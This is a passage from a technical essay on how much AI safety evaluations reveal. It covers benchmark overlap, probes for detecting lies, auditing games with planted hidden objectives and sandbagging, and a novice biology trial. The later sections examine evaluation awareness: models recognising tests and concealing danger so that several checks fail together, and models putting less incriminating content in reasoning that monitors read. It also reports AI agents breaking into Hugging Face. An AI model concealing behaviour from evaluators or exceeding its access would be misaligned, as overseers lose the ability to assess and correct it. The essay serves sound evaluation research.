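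In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues, in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They combined scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated it with the safety scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
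| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 79% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's view | −67% |

For comparison, *Safetywashing* cites a correlation of 82% between the mathematics scores on two American college entrance exams. The paper warns that a developer could train a larger model and present the resulting rise in its safety scores as progress on safety, a practice it calls "safetywashing".

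Ren and colleagues counted the negative correlations as low, which suits their purpose because a larger model won't improve those scores. But the sign doesn't affect how useful a correlation is for prediction. An evaluator who knows a model's capability can predict its sycophancy score about as well with a correlation of −67% as with one of +67%.

In later studies, the correlation between safety and general ability varied with the benchmark and how it was scored. It was only about 0.10 in *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take harmful actions. In Wang and colleagues' study, accuracy on R-Judge, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe correlated at only 0.16. More knowledgeable models were also somewhat less likely to avoid blackmail and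 leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

A benchmark score that merely tracks general capability is a poor substitute for Y when Y is whether the model behaves well. But when Y is whether the model has a dangerous capability, as in the running example, a good test should track general capability to some extent, and general benchmarks that the developer has already run may provide much of the information.

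Those general benchmarks overlap heavily. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they share. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other published scores with a median error of about 4 points. The researchers add that a predictable benchmark may still be worth running because it can show where a model fails and how it handles new kinds of data.

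### From correlation to CMI

When two benchmarks are strongly correlated, the second adds little information about what both measure. Suppose HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both measure refusal strictness, with unrelated, bell-shaped errors of equal size. A correlation of 0.89 then implies that one gives 1.59 bits of information about strictness and the other adds only 0.46.

Correlation between two tests can determine whether the second is worth running. Suppose an evaluator who already has A's result can run another quick test with the same error rates and the same cost of 0.1. If its errors are unrelated to A's, it adds 0.142 bits, and after a positive A it is worth 0.14, slightly more than it costs. If its verdicts instead correlate with A's at 0.89, because it repeats A's verdict on 86% of models and gives an independent one on the rest, it adds 0.013 bits and is worth 0.02 after a positive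 A. After a negative A it is worth nothing in either case, because a positive result would raise the probability of danger only to 9.7%, too low to change the decision. The deep test B adds 0.202 bits. An evaluator who has already run one refusal benchmark is usually better off spending the next hour on something other than a second one.

The calculation depends on why the second test agrees with A, which a correlation doesn't show. To find out whether two tests share errors, an evaluator has to know which models are dangerous, and none of these studies measured real-world harm. Most of their benchmarks test what a model is willing to say or do, and even the biology questions in WMDP test knowledge, not whether anyone could use that knowledge to make a weapon. None of the studies compares a benchmark with a human trial or an expert red-teaming exercise, so an evaluator can't use them to estimate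 how much B would add to A.

One result from Wang and colleagues comes fairly close to a CMI. After adjusting for two knowledge tests, they found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests that they combined with known tricks for getting past refusals. If the scores were normally distributed, a correlation r would correspond to −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits, so AgentHarm would give 0.53 bits about the StrongREJECT score beyond what the knowledge tests give. But the comparison included only 19 models, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97, or about 0.02 to 2 bits. AgentHarm is also only predicting the score on another benchmark here, and both benchmarks score much the same behaviour.

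A weak correlation is just as hard to interpret. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026), which studies 12 benchmarks for AI that deals with the physical world, points out that a benchmark may be hard to predict from the others because it measures something distinct or because it is noisy. For example, a benchmark that assigned scores at random would look the least redundant, even though it would add no information.

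### The one model being judged

A correlation across many models can leave much uncertainty about the single model an evaluator has to judge. Even with a correlation of 0.89, and assuming normally distributed scores, a model at the median on HarmBench has a 95% chance of falling between the 19th and 81st percentiles on SORRY-Bench. Part of that spread may be noise, and part may be a real difference in how the model handles the two sets of requests.

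The spread matters more when the new model's peers are alike. The models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study range from about one billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and large differences between models make correlations stronger. If frontier models varied half as much in refusal strictness and the noise stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.89 to 0.67.

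The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. In *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark correlate at about +0.50 across 4,576 models, but at −0.64 within a chosen group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size. Larger models do better on both benchmarks, which hides the trade-off seen within the smaller group.

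Testing only a few models can also make two benchmarks appear to trade off when they don't. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and the share of safe R-Judge records that models recognised as safe in their first seven models, but +0.02 in 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A correlation from seven models is therefore too unreliable to justify dropping or keeping a test.

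Two safety tests can rate the same model very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models, 0.89, but recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge as safe. AgentHarm's score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, regardless of whether it refused, so a small model may score well partly because it can't do the work. An evaluator who saw only the AgentHarm score could mistake this inability for caution and fail to anticipate that a more capable version might complete more of the harmful tasks.

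After running HarmBench in full, an evaluator can use the result to predict the model's SORRY-Bench score, then test that prediction with about ten SORRY-Bench questions. If the answers fit the prediction, the rest of SORRY-Bench would probably add little information. If they are far from it, the usual correlation between the two benchmarks predicts this model's score poorly, and SORRY-Bench is worth running in full.

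## What probes, deeper access and human trials add

Measuring what a deep test adds requires running it alongside a cheaper one on models whose true status is known. The studies of benchmark overlap compare quick tests only with each other. A few experiments go beyond quick tests by using deeper access to a model's internals, teams searching for a hidden flaw, or novices working in a laboratory.

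### Trading access against data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three things that an auditor might ask for. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learns from examples with known answers. They changed how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use and how many parameters it had, and did this for three tasks:

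| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 large language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

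At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the numbers behind the answer, such as the probability the model gave to each word. Each further level added one of the hidden layers, which hold the model's intermediate calculations. The layers were added in order from the output back towards the input.

Goyal and colleagues plot the results as curves, each joining the combinations of two resources that give the same score. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for having less of one resource by using more of the other. Where it runs parallel to one resource's axis, more of that resource makes no difference. The curves slightly overstate the auditor's performance because they show the best of 64 runs for each combination. The figures below are averages unless stated otherwise.

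In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Deeper access lowered the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe lowered it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries lowered it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs has little need to see the classifier's internals.

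Detecting swapped answers, by contrast, took both multiple queries and deeper access. A probe that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50), however many queries it had, and a probe trained on one query per model stayed near chance, whatever its access. On average, adding the raw score behind the prediction raised the AUC by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by another 0.05.

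These gains depend on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues chose each false answer so that the classifier was about as confident in it as in the true one. In an earlier version without this step, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

### One hidden layer and many transcripts

For the third task, the researchers used recorded conversations in which a user asks whether a statement is true. In some of them, hidden instructions told the model to deceive the user. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. With the largest probe, the averages over the four models were:

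| What the probe can see | AUC with 100 transcripts | AUC with 3,000 transcripts | Information added, with 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.32 bits |
| Also the probabilities of the words | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.07 bits |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.30 bits |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.03 bits |

Nearly all the benefit of white-box access came from the first hidden layer the probe could reach. On average, 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer gave slightly worse results than 100 transcripts with one. But an auditor of Mistral's model could use more transcripts instead of a hidden layer, because 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities gave an AUC of 0.86, against 0.85 for 100 transcripts with one hidden layer. For Qwen's model, no amount of data in the study came close to making up for the lack of a hidden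 layer.

A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and ordinary logistic regression did about as well as the best neural networks. Computing power is therefore unlikely to limit this kind of audit.

An auditor negotiating with a developer could use these results to ask for the activations of one layer instead of the whole model, which would expose fewer secrets. But the benefit of deeper access varies by model. With a small probe and 3,000 transcripts, the reply alone gave an AUC of 0.78 for Mistral's model and 0.91 for Google's Gemma, and full access added 0.21 and 0.08. An access rule that suits one model may therefore require too much or too little access for another.

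Real auditors often have less to work with. Goyal and colleagues report that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

### From a better score to bits

The last column of the table estimates CMI by the log-loss method. Goyal and colleagues report each probe's average log loss on statements it hasn't seen, as a check on whether larger probes would help. The loss was 0.461 nats with the reply alone, 0.412 with word probabilities, 0.204 with one hidden layer and 0.183 with all six. Each level of access includes everything in the level before, so each fall in the loss estimates how much information the new access adds. Roughly half of the replies were lies, so the initial uncertainty was about 0.98 bits, and the column's first figure, 0.32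 bits, is the fall from there to the loss with the reply alone.

Like CMI, a gain in AUC compares predictions with and without the new evidence. But AUC depends only on ranking and can't exceed 1, so improvements near that limit look small. The first hidden layer adds about twice as much as the word probabilities when measured by AUC (0.077 against 0.041), but about four times as much when measured in bits.

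The average error in the fairness task has a different scale problem. If the distribution of errors keeps the same shape, halving the errors always gives one bit of information about the gap. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 would then be as informative as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, although it is five times as large.

The figures in bits also depend on the probes, and better probes might extract more information from the same access. With all six hidden layers, the probes fitted their training transcripts almost perfectly, with a log loss of 0.002 nats, so they were probably overconfident about new statements. In that case, the deeper layers contain more information than the table's 0.03 bits.

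### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

A more serious problem appeared when Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on other kinds of lie without retraining them. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For Llama, the only one of the four models with data on every kind, the results were:

| Kind of lie | AUC from question and reply | AUC with full access |
|---|---|---|
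| A false description of itself | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Denying knowledge to a user who states a harmful purpose | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Choosing a wrong answer for such a user | 0.41 | 0.49 |

In the last row, the probe with full access did no better than chance. More training data often made probes worse too. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average AUC on new kinds of lie by 0.015 to 0.028 for probes with access to hidden layers, but raised it for probes without that access.

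Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned partly to recognise the instruction to lie. That instruction was in the audited model's input but not the probe's, and it could have left traces in the hidden layers. The self-descriptions fit this explanation, because some of those conversations also included an instruction to lie, and there the probe did best on Llama. So the 0.30 bits from the first hidden layer are information about whether a reply is a lie told on instruction. The figure could be much lower for lies that a model tells unprompted.

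The AUC isn't always lower with full access, however. When Qwen's model denied having knowledge that a user wanted for a harmful purpose, full access raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.87. An auditor can't tell in advance whether full access will raise or lower the AUC, so it makes sense to try a probe on at least one unfamiliar kind of lie before paying for access to use it.

### Searching for a hidden objective

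Auditors use a probe to test for something they have already chosen to look for. In an auditing game, by contrast, researchers give a model a secret flaw and ask others to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit errors in its reward system and to conceal this. Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model through an API.

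The game involved only one model and four teams, so it is limited evidence for deeper access, though it is often cited as such. If one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a 25% chance that it would be the team with only the API. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. A single team with more access did badly in a later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether it could identify models that hid their abilities. In the final game, the team classified one of five models correctly, and two of five once it could also train them.

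*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The 56 models cover every combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then named ten possible behaviours. It succeeded if any was right.

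Every version of the agent could chat with the model, and most had one further tool. The experiment therefore measures what a tool adds to a cheap test, which is the comparison an evaluator needs:

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and the best black-box tool | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Chat and a white-box tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

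The best tool needed no access to the model's internals. A second AI model wrote many varied openings of plain text, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. The next two tools, with success rates of 53.2% and 51.6%, also used a second model to write varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than chat.

White-box tools helped only with some models. Five of them raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the average by three to four percentage points. No tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training.

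CMI can't be negative, so a tool can't reduce what a perfect investigator learns. The lower success rates come from how the agent used the tools. Steering models towards honesty often produced false admissions of faults, and the agent wasted effort following these up. It also ignored useful tools, and never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The agent could do worse with more evidence, like the developer who misread two negative results.

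White-box audits may still be worth paying for. The agent lacked the access to training data that the successful teams in 2025 had, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the internals. In one example, the agent recognised hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model. A tool that picks out the concepts active inside the model raised that to eight, and another white-box tool raised it to 14. But two black-box tools each raised it to 15, so an auditor who had already used one of those would have gained little from the internals.

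The experiment also has fewer independent cases than its 56 models and thousands of runs suggest, because the main results come from one base model and 14 behaviours. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate. An evaluator needs that rate to calculate how much an audit would reveal about whether a new model has any hidden behaviour.

### A trial with novices

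Biology has the clearest case of cheap and expensive tests giving different results. By mid-2025, leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting, as o3 did in virology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the $1.9 million trial that tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory.

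Researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 novices to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions and worked without instruction. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group they came from.

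Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

Results for AI looked somewhat better on the separate tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing how few people had finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. That analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison,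 which the researchers had registered in advance.

There are plausible reasons why the trial found less benefit than the benchmark results suggested. Benchmark questions come from experts and use technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

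### How far the trial should move a judgement

Before the results were known, Hong and colleagues asked experts and superforecasters to predict them. The forecasts were 27% for the AI group and 12% for the internet group, a ratio of 2.25. Suppose an evaluator considers only two possibilities, that AI multiplies success by 2.25 or that it makes no difference, and calls the first dangerous. In the running example, the probability of danger after a positive result on quick test A is 42.9%.

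Nine people completed the core tasks, four of them in the AI group. The chance of this split is about 24% if AI makes no difference and about 8% if AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25. The result is about three times as likely if the model is safe, so by Bayes' rule the probability of danger falls from 42.9% to 19%.

That large change removes 0.28 bits of uncertainty. But 19% is still above the 10% threshold, so the developer would keep the extra safeguards. The pooled analysis would change the evaluator's estimate less, because it suggests that AI probably helps a little.

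Because the interval is wide, the conclusion also depends on how danger is defined. If the pooled estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is roughly a 12% chance that AI at least doubles success on a typical task, and roughly a 3% chance that it multiplies success by 2.5 or more. A developer should use extra safeguards if its threshold for danger is a doubling, but not if it is a factor of 2.5. The estimate applies to novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case, since later models and more practised users may do better.

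The trial was less informative than planned because so few people succeeded. The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and chose a sample size that would give a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

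In the running example, that loss of sensitivity removes all of the trial's value. Take a trial with a false-positive rate of 5%, run after a positive result on A:

| Chance of detecting a real effect | Probability of danger after a negative trial | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.3% | 1.57 |
| 73% | 17.6% | 0 |
| 36% | 33.6% | 0 |

The trial is worth more than its cost of 1 at 90%, because a negative result would bring the probability below the 10% threshold only at that level.

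Researchers can recover some of the lost information by recording more than success or failure. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group. For each task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. Recording the steps cost little extra, but it measures progress towards the dangerous capability rather than the capability itself, so an evaluator must decide how much partial progress matters.

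Hong and colleagues also suggest larger pilot studies to estimate how often novices succeed before setting the size of a trial. In the example, a pilot that revealed the low success rate would be worth up to 1 unit to the developer, because it would save the cost of a trial that could no longer change the decision.

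## When the truth is never observed or the model recognises the test

The novice trial recorded success at laboratory tasks but couldn't record whether anyone with the same help would go on to make a weapon. Every calculation so far assumes that evaluators know which past models were dangerous. The running example also assumes that tests A and B miss dangerous models for unrelated reasons. Evaluators can't check whether the two tests miss the same dangerous models unless they know which models were dangerous.

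### Stand-in targets

A record of catastrophic misuse would require catastrophes to have happened, and nobody has a record of past models' true aims. Analysts therefore use a stand-in for Y, often the result of the deep test. For example, they might measure how well a benchmark predicts the outcome of a human trial and treat that outcome as the truth.

If an analyst does this in the running example and makes B's result the target, B removes all the uncertainty about the target by definition. It therefore appears to add 0.72 bits after A, although it adds only 0.20 bits about danger. Most of the difference is noise, because B's 80 false alarms and 40 misses are now treated as part of the truth. A's sensitivity also appears to be 70% instead of 90%, because A is positive for only 168 of the 240 models that test positive on B.

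When the two tests agree, measuring against B's result causes the opposite error. Suppose a new quick test always gives the same result as B, with the same 40 misses and the same 80 false alarms. Measured against B's result, the quick test removes all 0.80 bits of uncertainty, so B appears to add nothing. That is correct, because B only repeats the quick result. But a third test that caught all 40 missed models would also score zero, because no uncertainty about B's result is left to remove. Measured against real danger, the quick test removes 0.275 bits of uncertainty and leaves 0.447, and 40 of the 760 models that both tests clear are dangerous. Comparing a quick test with a deep one can therefore show whether the quick test can replace the deep one, but not whether it is safe to stop testing.

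The label "safe" is the more doubtful of the two. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that passing a test proves a model has a capability, but failing doesn't prove the model lacks it. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Other researchers then built better tools around the same model, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt. An analyst who had recorded the model as safe after the first result would have counted a miss as a correct negative. The same problem affects tests for hidden aims. Researchers sometimes set up "honeypots", situations in which a model seems able to do harm unobserved, but good behaviour there doesn't establish that the model has good aims.

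### What could replace the missing records

Researchers can create models whose true status they know by planting a flaw, as the AuditBench team did with its 56 models. They can then measure an evaluation's sensitivity, and also its false-positive rate if the set includes models without the flaw. This doesn't give them a prior, because they choose how many models to corrupt, and it doesn't show that natural flaws resemble planted ones. In AuditBench, the value of the tools varied greatly with how the researchers had instilled the behaviour, so a sensitivity measured this way depends partly on the planting method.

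Incidents after release are more natural evidence than tests and can reveal dangers that every test missed. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that OpenAI checks its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents. But a lack of incidents is weak evidence of safety. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in its first year, a year without one lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to only 14.9%. Safeguards can also prevent incidents without making the underlying model less capable. For the worst harms, evidence from a first incident would come too late.

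Experts can judge past models without waiting for an incident, but their judgement also needs checking. For example, their forecasts for the novice trial were far too high. Experts also read test results, and if they call a past model safe partly because it passed A and B, evaluators can't use that verdict to find out how often A and B are wrong.

Because the error rates are unknown, the evaluator can instead work with ranges. If A is negative and B has a false-positive rate of 10%, B is worth its cost when its sensitivity is at least 63%. An evaluator who believes the sensitivity is between 70% and 95% can order B without choosing an exact figure. If the range is 40% to 90%, the calculation doesn't settle whether to run B, but it does show that the decision depends on B's sensitivity. Somebody still has to choose the ends of the range, and may have little evidence beyond planted flaws, incidents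 and expert opinion.

### When the next model differs

Even perfect records describe older models. Barnett and Thiergart criticise the common practice of testing for milder "precursor" abilities and treating a model without them as safe to develop further. This works only if the precursor appears well before the dangerous ability. The two could appear together, or the gap could be shorter than the interval between tests.

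The relation between two measurements can also change from one model to the next. Some of the clearest figures concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. The UK's AISI measured it in two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, and Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the results:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
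|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being in a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

In the older model, the rate of unprompted mentions was almost equal to the recognition rate found by asking, so counting mentions looked like a reasonable way to estimate recognition. In the newer model, unprompted mentions fell while recognition apparently rose. Applying the older model's ratio would therefore have given an estimated recognition rate of 2.6%, about a seventeenth of what AISI found by asking.

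A similar change affects tests that rely on reading a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and has more control over what it writes there. A miss rate measured on Sol may therefore be too low for Astra. The best precaution is to measure error rates again on the newest model available or, if that is impossible, to widen the range of assumed error rates.

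### Two tests that fail together

Evaluation awareness matters most for the assumption of unrelated errors, because one cause can then defeat several tests. Suppose that half of dangerous models recognise any test and show nothing, so that they always test negative. The other half behave as before, and A catches 90% of them and B 80%. Safe models raise the same false alarms as ever. The thousand imaginary models now divide like this:

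| Results | Models | Of these, dangerous | Posterior | Posterior with unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A positive, B positive | 96 | 72 | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| A positive, B negative | 234 | 18 | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| A negative, B positive | 64 | 8 | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| A negative, B negative | 606 | 102 | 16.8% | 0.8% |

Two negative results previously lowered the probability of danger from 20% to 0.8%. Now they lower it only to 16.8%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the developer should use extra safeguards.

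The advice about when to run B reverses too. After a negative A, the probability of danger is 16.4%, and it stays above 10% whatever the result of B. B then gives 0.001 bits of information and is worth nothing, down from 1.52. After a positive A, the probability is 27.3%, and a negative B lowers it to 7.7%. The developer can then drop the extra safeguards, which makes B worth 1.64. B is useful after a positive A because a model that has tested positive can't be one of those that show nothing.

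Oddly, in the third row, a positive B after a negative A lowers the probability of danger from 16.4% to 12.5%, because it rules out a concealing model. This assumes that concealing models never raise even a false alarm, though real ones might. The effect would then be weaker, but a clean record would still be less reassuring than it seems if some dangerous models test positive less often than safe ones.

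A developer who doesn't know about the shared cause will follow the old plan of running A, running B if A is negative, and releasing with standard safeguards if both are negative. Including the cost of testing, this plan now loses 14.9 per model, whereas running no tests and always using extra safeguards would lose 10.

The share of one half is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. But the decision after two negative results depends only on whether the share is above or below about 27%. For a single model, the share is the chance that it would recognise both tests and show nothing if it were dangerous. An evaluator who can't rule out a share above 27% shouldn't treat two negatives as clearance.

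### A third test

After two negatives, the evaluator might consider another test with B's error rates. If recognition makes that test fail too, it adds 0.013 bits of information and isn't worth its cost. A third negative would then leave the probability of danger at 18.1%, slightly higher than before.

Now suppose that the third test works equally well whether or not the model recognises it, and that it catches 80% of all dangerous models, concealing or not. It adds 0.245 bits. A positive result raises the probability of danger to 61.8%. A negative one lowers it to 4.3%, so the developer can finally use standard safeguards with some confidence. The test is worth 4.46, and it would be worth its cost even if it caught only 57% of dangerous models, well below B's nominal 80%. The developer would do even better to skip B and run this test straight after a negative result from A.

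Recognising the test is only one possible cause of shared errors. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that AI models used as judges can overlook harmful information and may favour models from their own company. If the same judge grades both tests, they share its mistakes. Using a different judge for one of them is a cheap way to separate the errors.

It is harder to find a test that a model can't undermine by recognising it. One approach is to make the test resemble real use. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. According to the card, though, an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

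### How evaluators measure recognition

An evaluator can estimate recognition by asking the model, by reading its reasoning or by examining its internals.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested in *EvalDetectBench* whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions about them, such as whether the exchange served a real need or measured performance. A model's score for each transcript was the share of answers that called the transcript a test. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, well above the 0.5 that guessing would give. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

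How well a model appears to recognise tests depends partly on the method. When Li and colleagues used a fixed set of questions for every model, they underestimated some models' AUC by up to 0.08, so they chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. The source of the real transcripts also mattered, and it can change which model appears most aware. All the models rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. Different questions can also produce opposite answers about the same transcript. On a benchmark of professional work, GPT-5.4 almost always answered that the exchange was for a practical purpose, but when asked a different question, it usually answered that the exchange came from a test.

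Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how well a model recognises tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which they didn't test. The question itself may also make the model consider that it is being tested. They use the AUC because it doesn't change if the question raises all scores equally, but it can change if the question raises some scores more than others.

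Reading a model's reasoning gives a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without writing it down. Li and colleagues recount that Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of its runs in a study of scheming, and that Anthropic reported a rise in the rate from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic described the rate as significantly higher for Claude Sonnet 5 than for earlier models in its June 2026 system card. It also reported that Mythos 5 had significant rates of awareness that the model did not always put into words.

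The recognition that matters most to an evaluator lies between the two bounds. It happens during the test and leaves no trace in the text, so evaluators look for it in the model's activations. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, internal analysis suggested that the model was treating the exchange as a possible test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

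It is hard to know how far to trust such a figure, because there is normally no true answer to compare it with. Donnelly and colleagues created a known answer by training Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, to put the symbol § in its response whenever it recognised a test, and to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. When told in the prompt that the exchange was an evaluation, the model used the symbol on 94% of HarmBench requests, compared with 5% without that statement. When told that it was not an evaluation, the model used the symbol less than 1% of the time on every dataset they tried.

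They then checked whether three kinds of tool could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. None of the tools had been fitted to the trained model, so none had learned what the symbol meant:

| Tool | Median AUC of the best version |
|---|---|
| Probes (simple classifiers fitted to activations) | 0.66 |
| Jacobian Lens (translates activations into likely words) | 0.72 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) | 0.63 |

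Those results come from the best of ten probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 of the oracle, so the selection bias described earlier makes the tools look better than they are. On one of the four datasets, all three tools were close to chance. Four of the probes, including one based on Anthropic's method, had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. A test that reads a model's internals may fail for different reasons than A and B do, but these tools are far less accurate than the third test in the example.

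The planted symbol tracked signs of an exam question, such as a multiple-choice format, and appeared on nearly every question in MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark. It was rare on most safety benchmarks, although those were where the original model most often wrote that someone might be testing its behaviour. The experiment therefore measures how well tools detect one model's recognition of exam questions, but safety evaluators may care more about whether a model recognises that its behaviour is being tested.

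### From recognition to concealment

A high recognition rate makes two tests fail together only if the model also behaves differently when it recognises them. In the example, even if a dangerous model were certain to recognise both A and B, two negative results would still justify standard safeguards unless the model had at least a 27% chance of then showing no sign of danger in either test.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and others in which it had at most small effects on their answers. Anthropic found only modest effects on Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour, but called the signs of awareness a trend worth watching. Researchers quoted by NPR also disagree about how serious the problem is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote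 that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue any very long-term goal.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating awareness as one quantity. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, distinguished two kinds in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B. Sometimes the model wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. When the researchers inserted such reasoning into runs that had none, 10 of 11 insertions moved compliance in the expected direction. Recognising a test can therefore raise or lower a score, and an evaluator who reduces the overall rate of awareness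 may leave the kind that affects safety unchanged.

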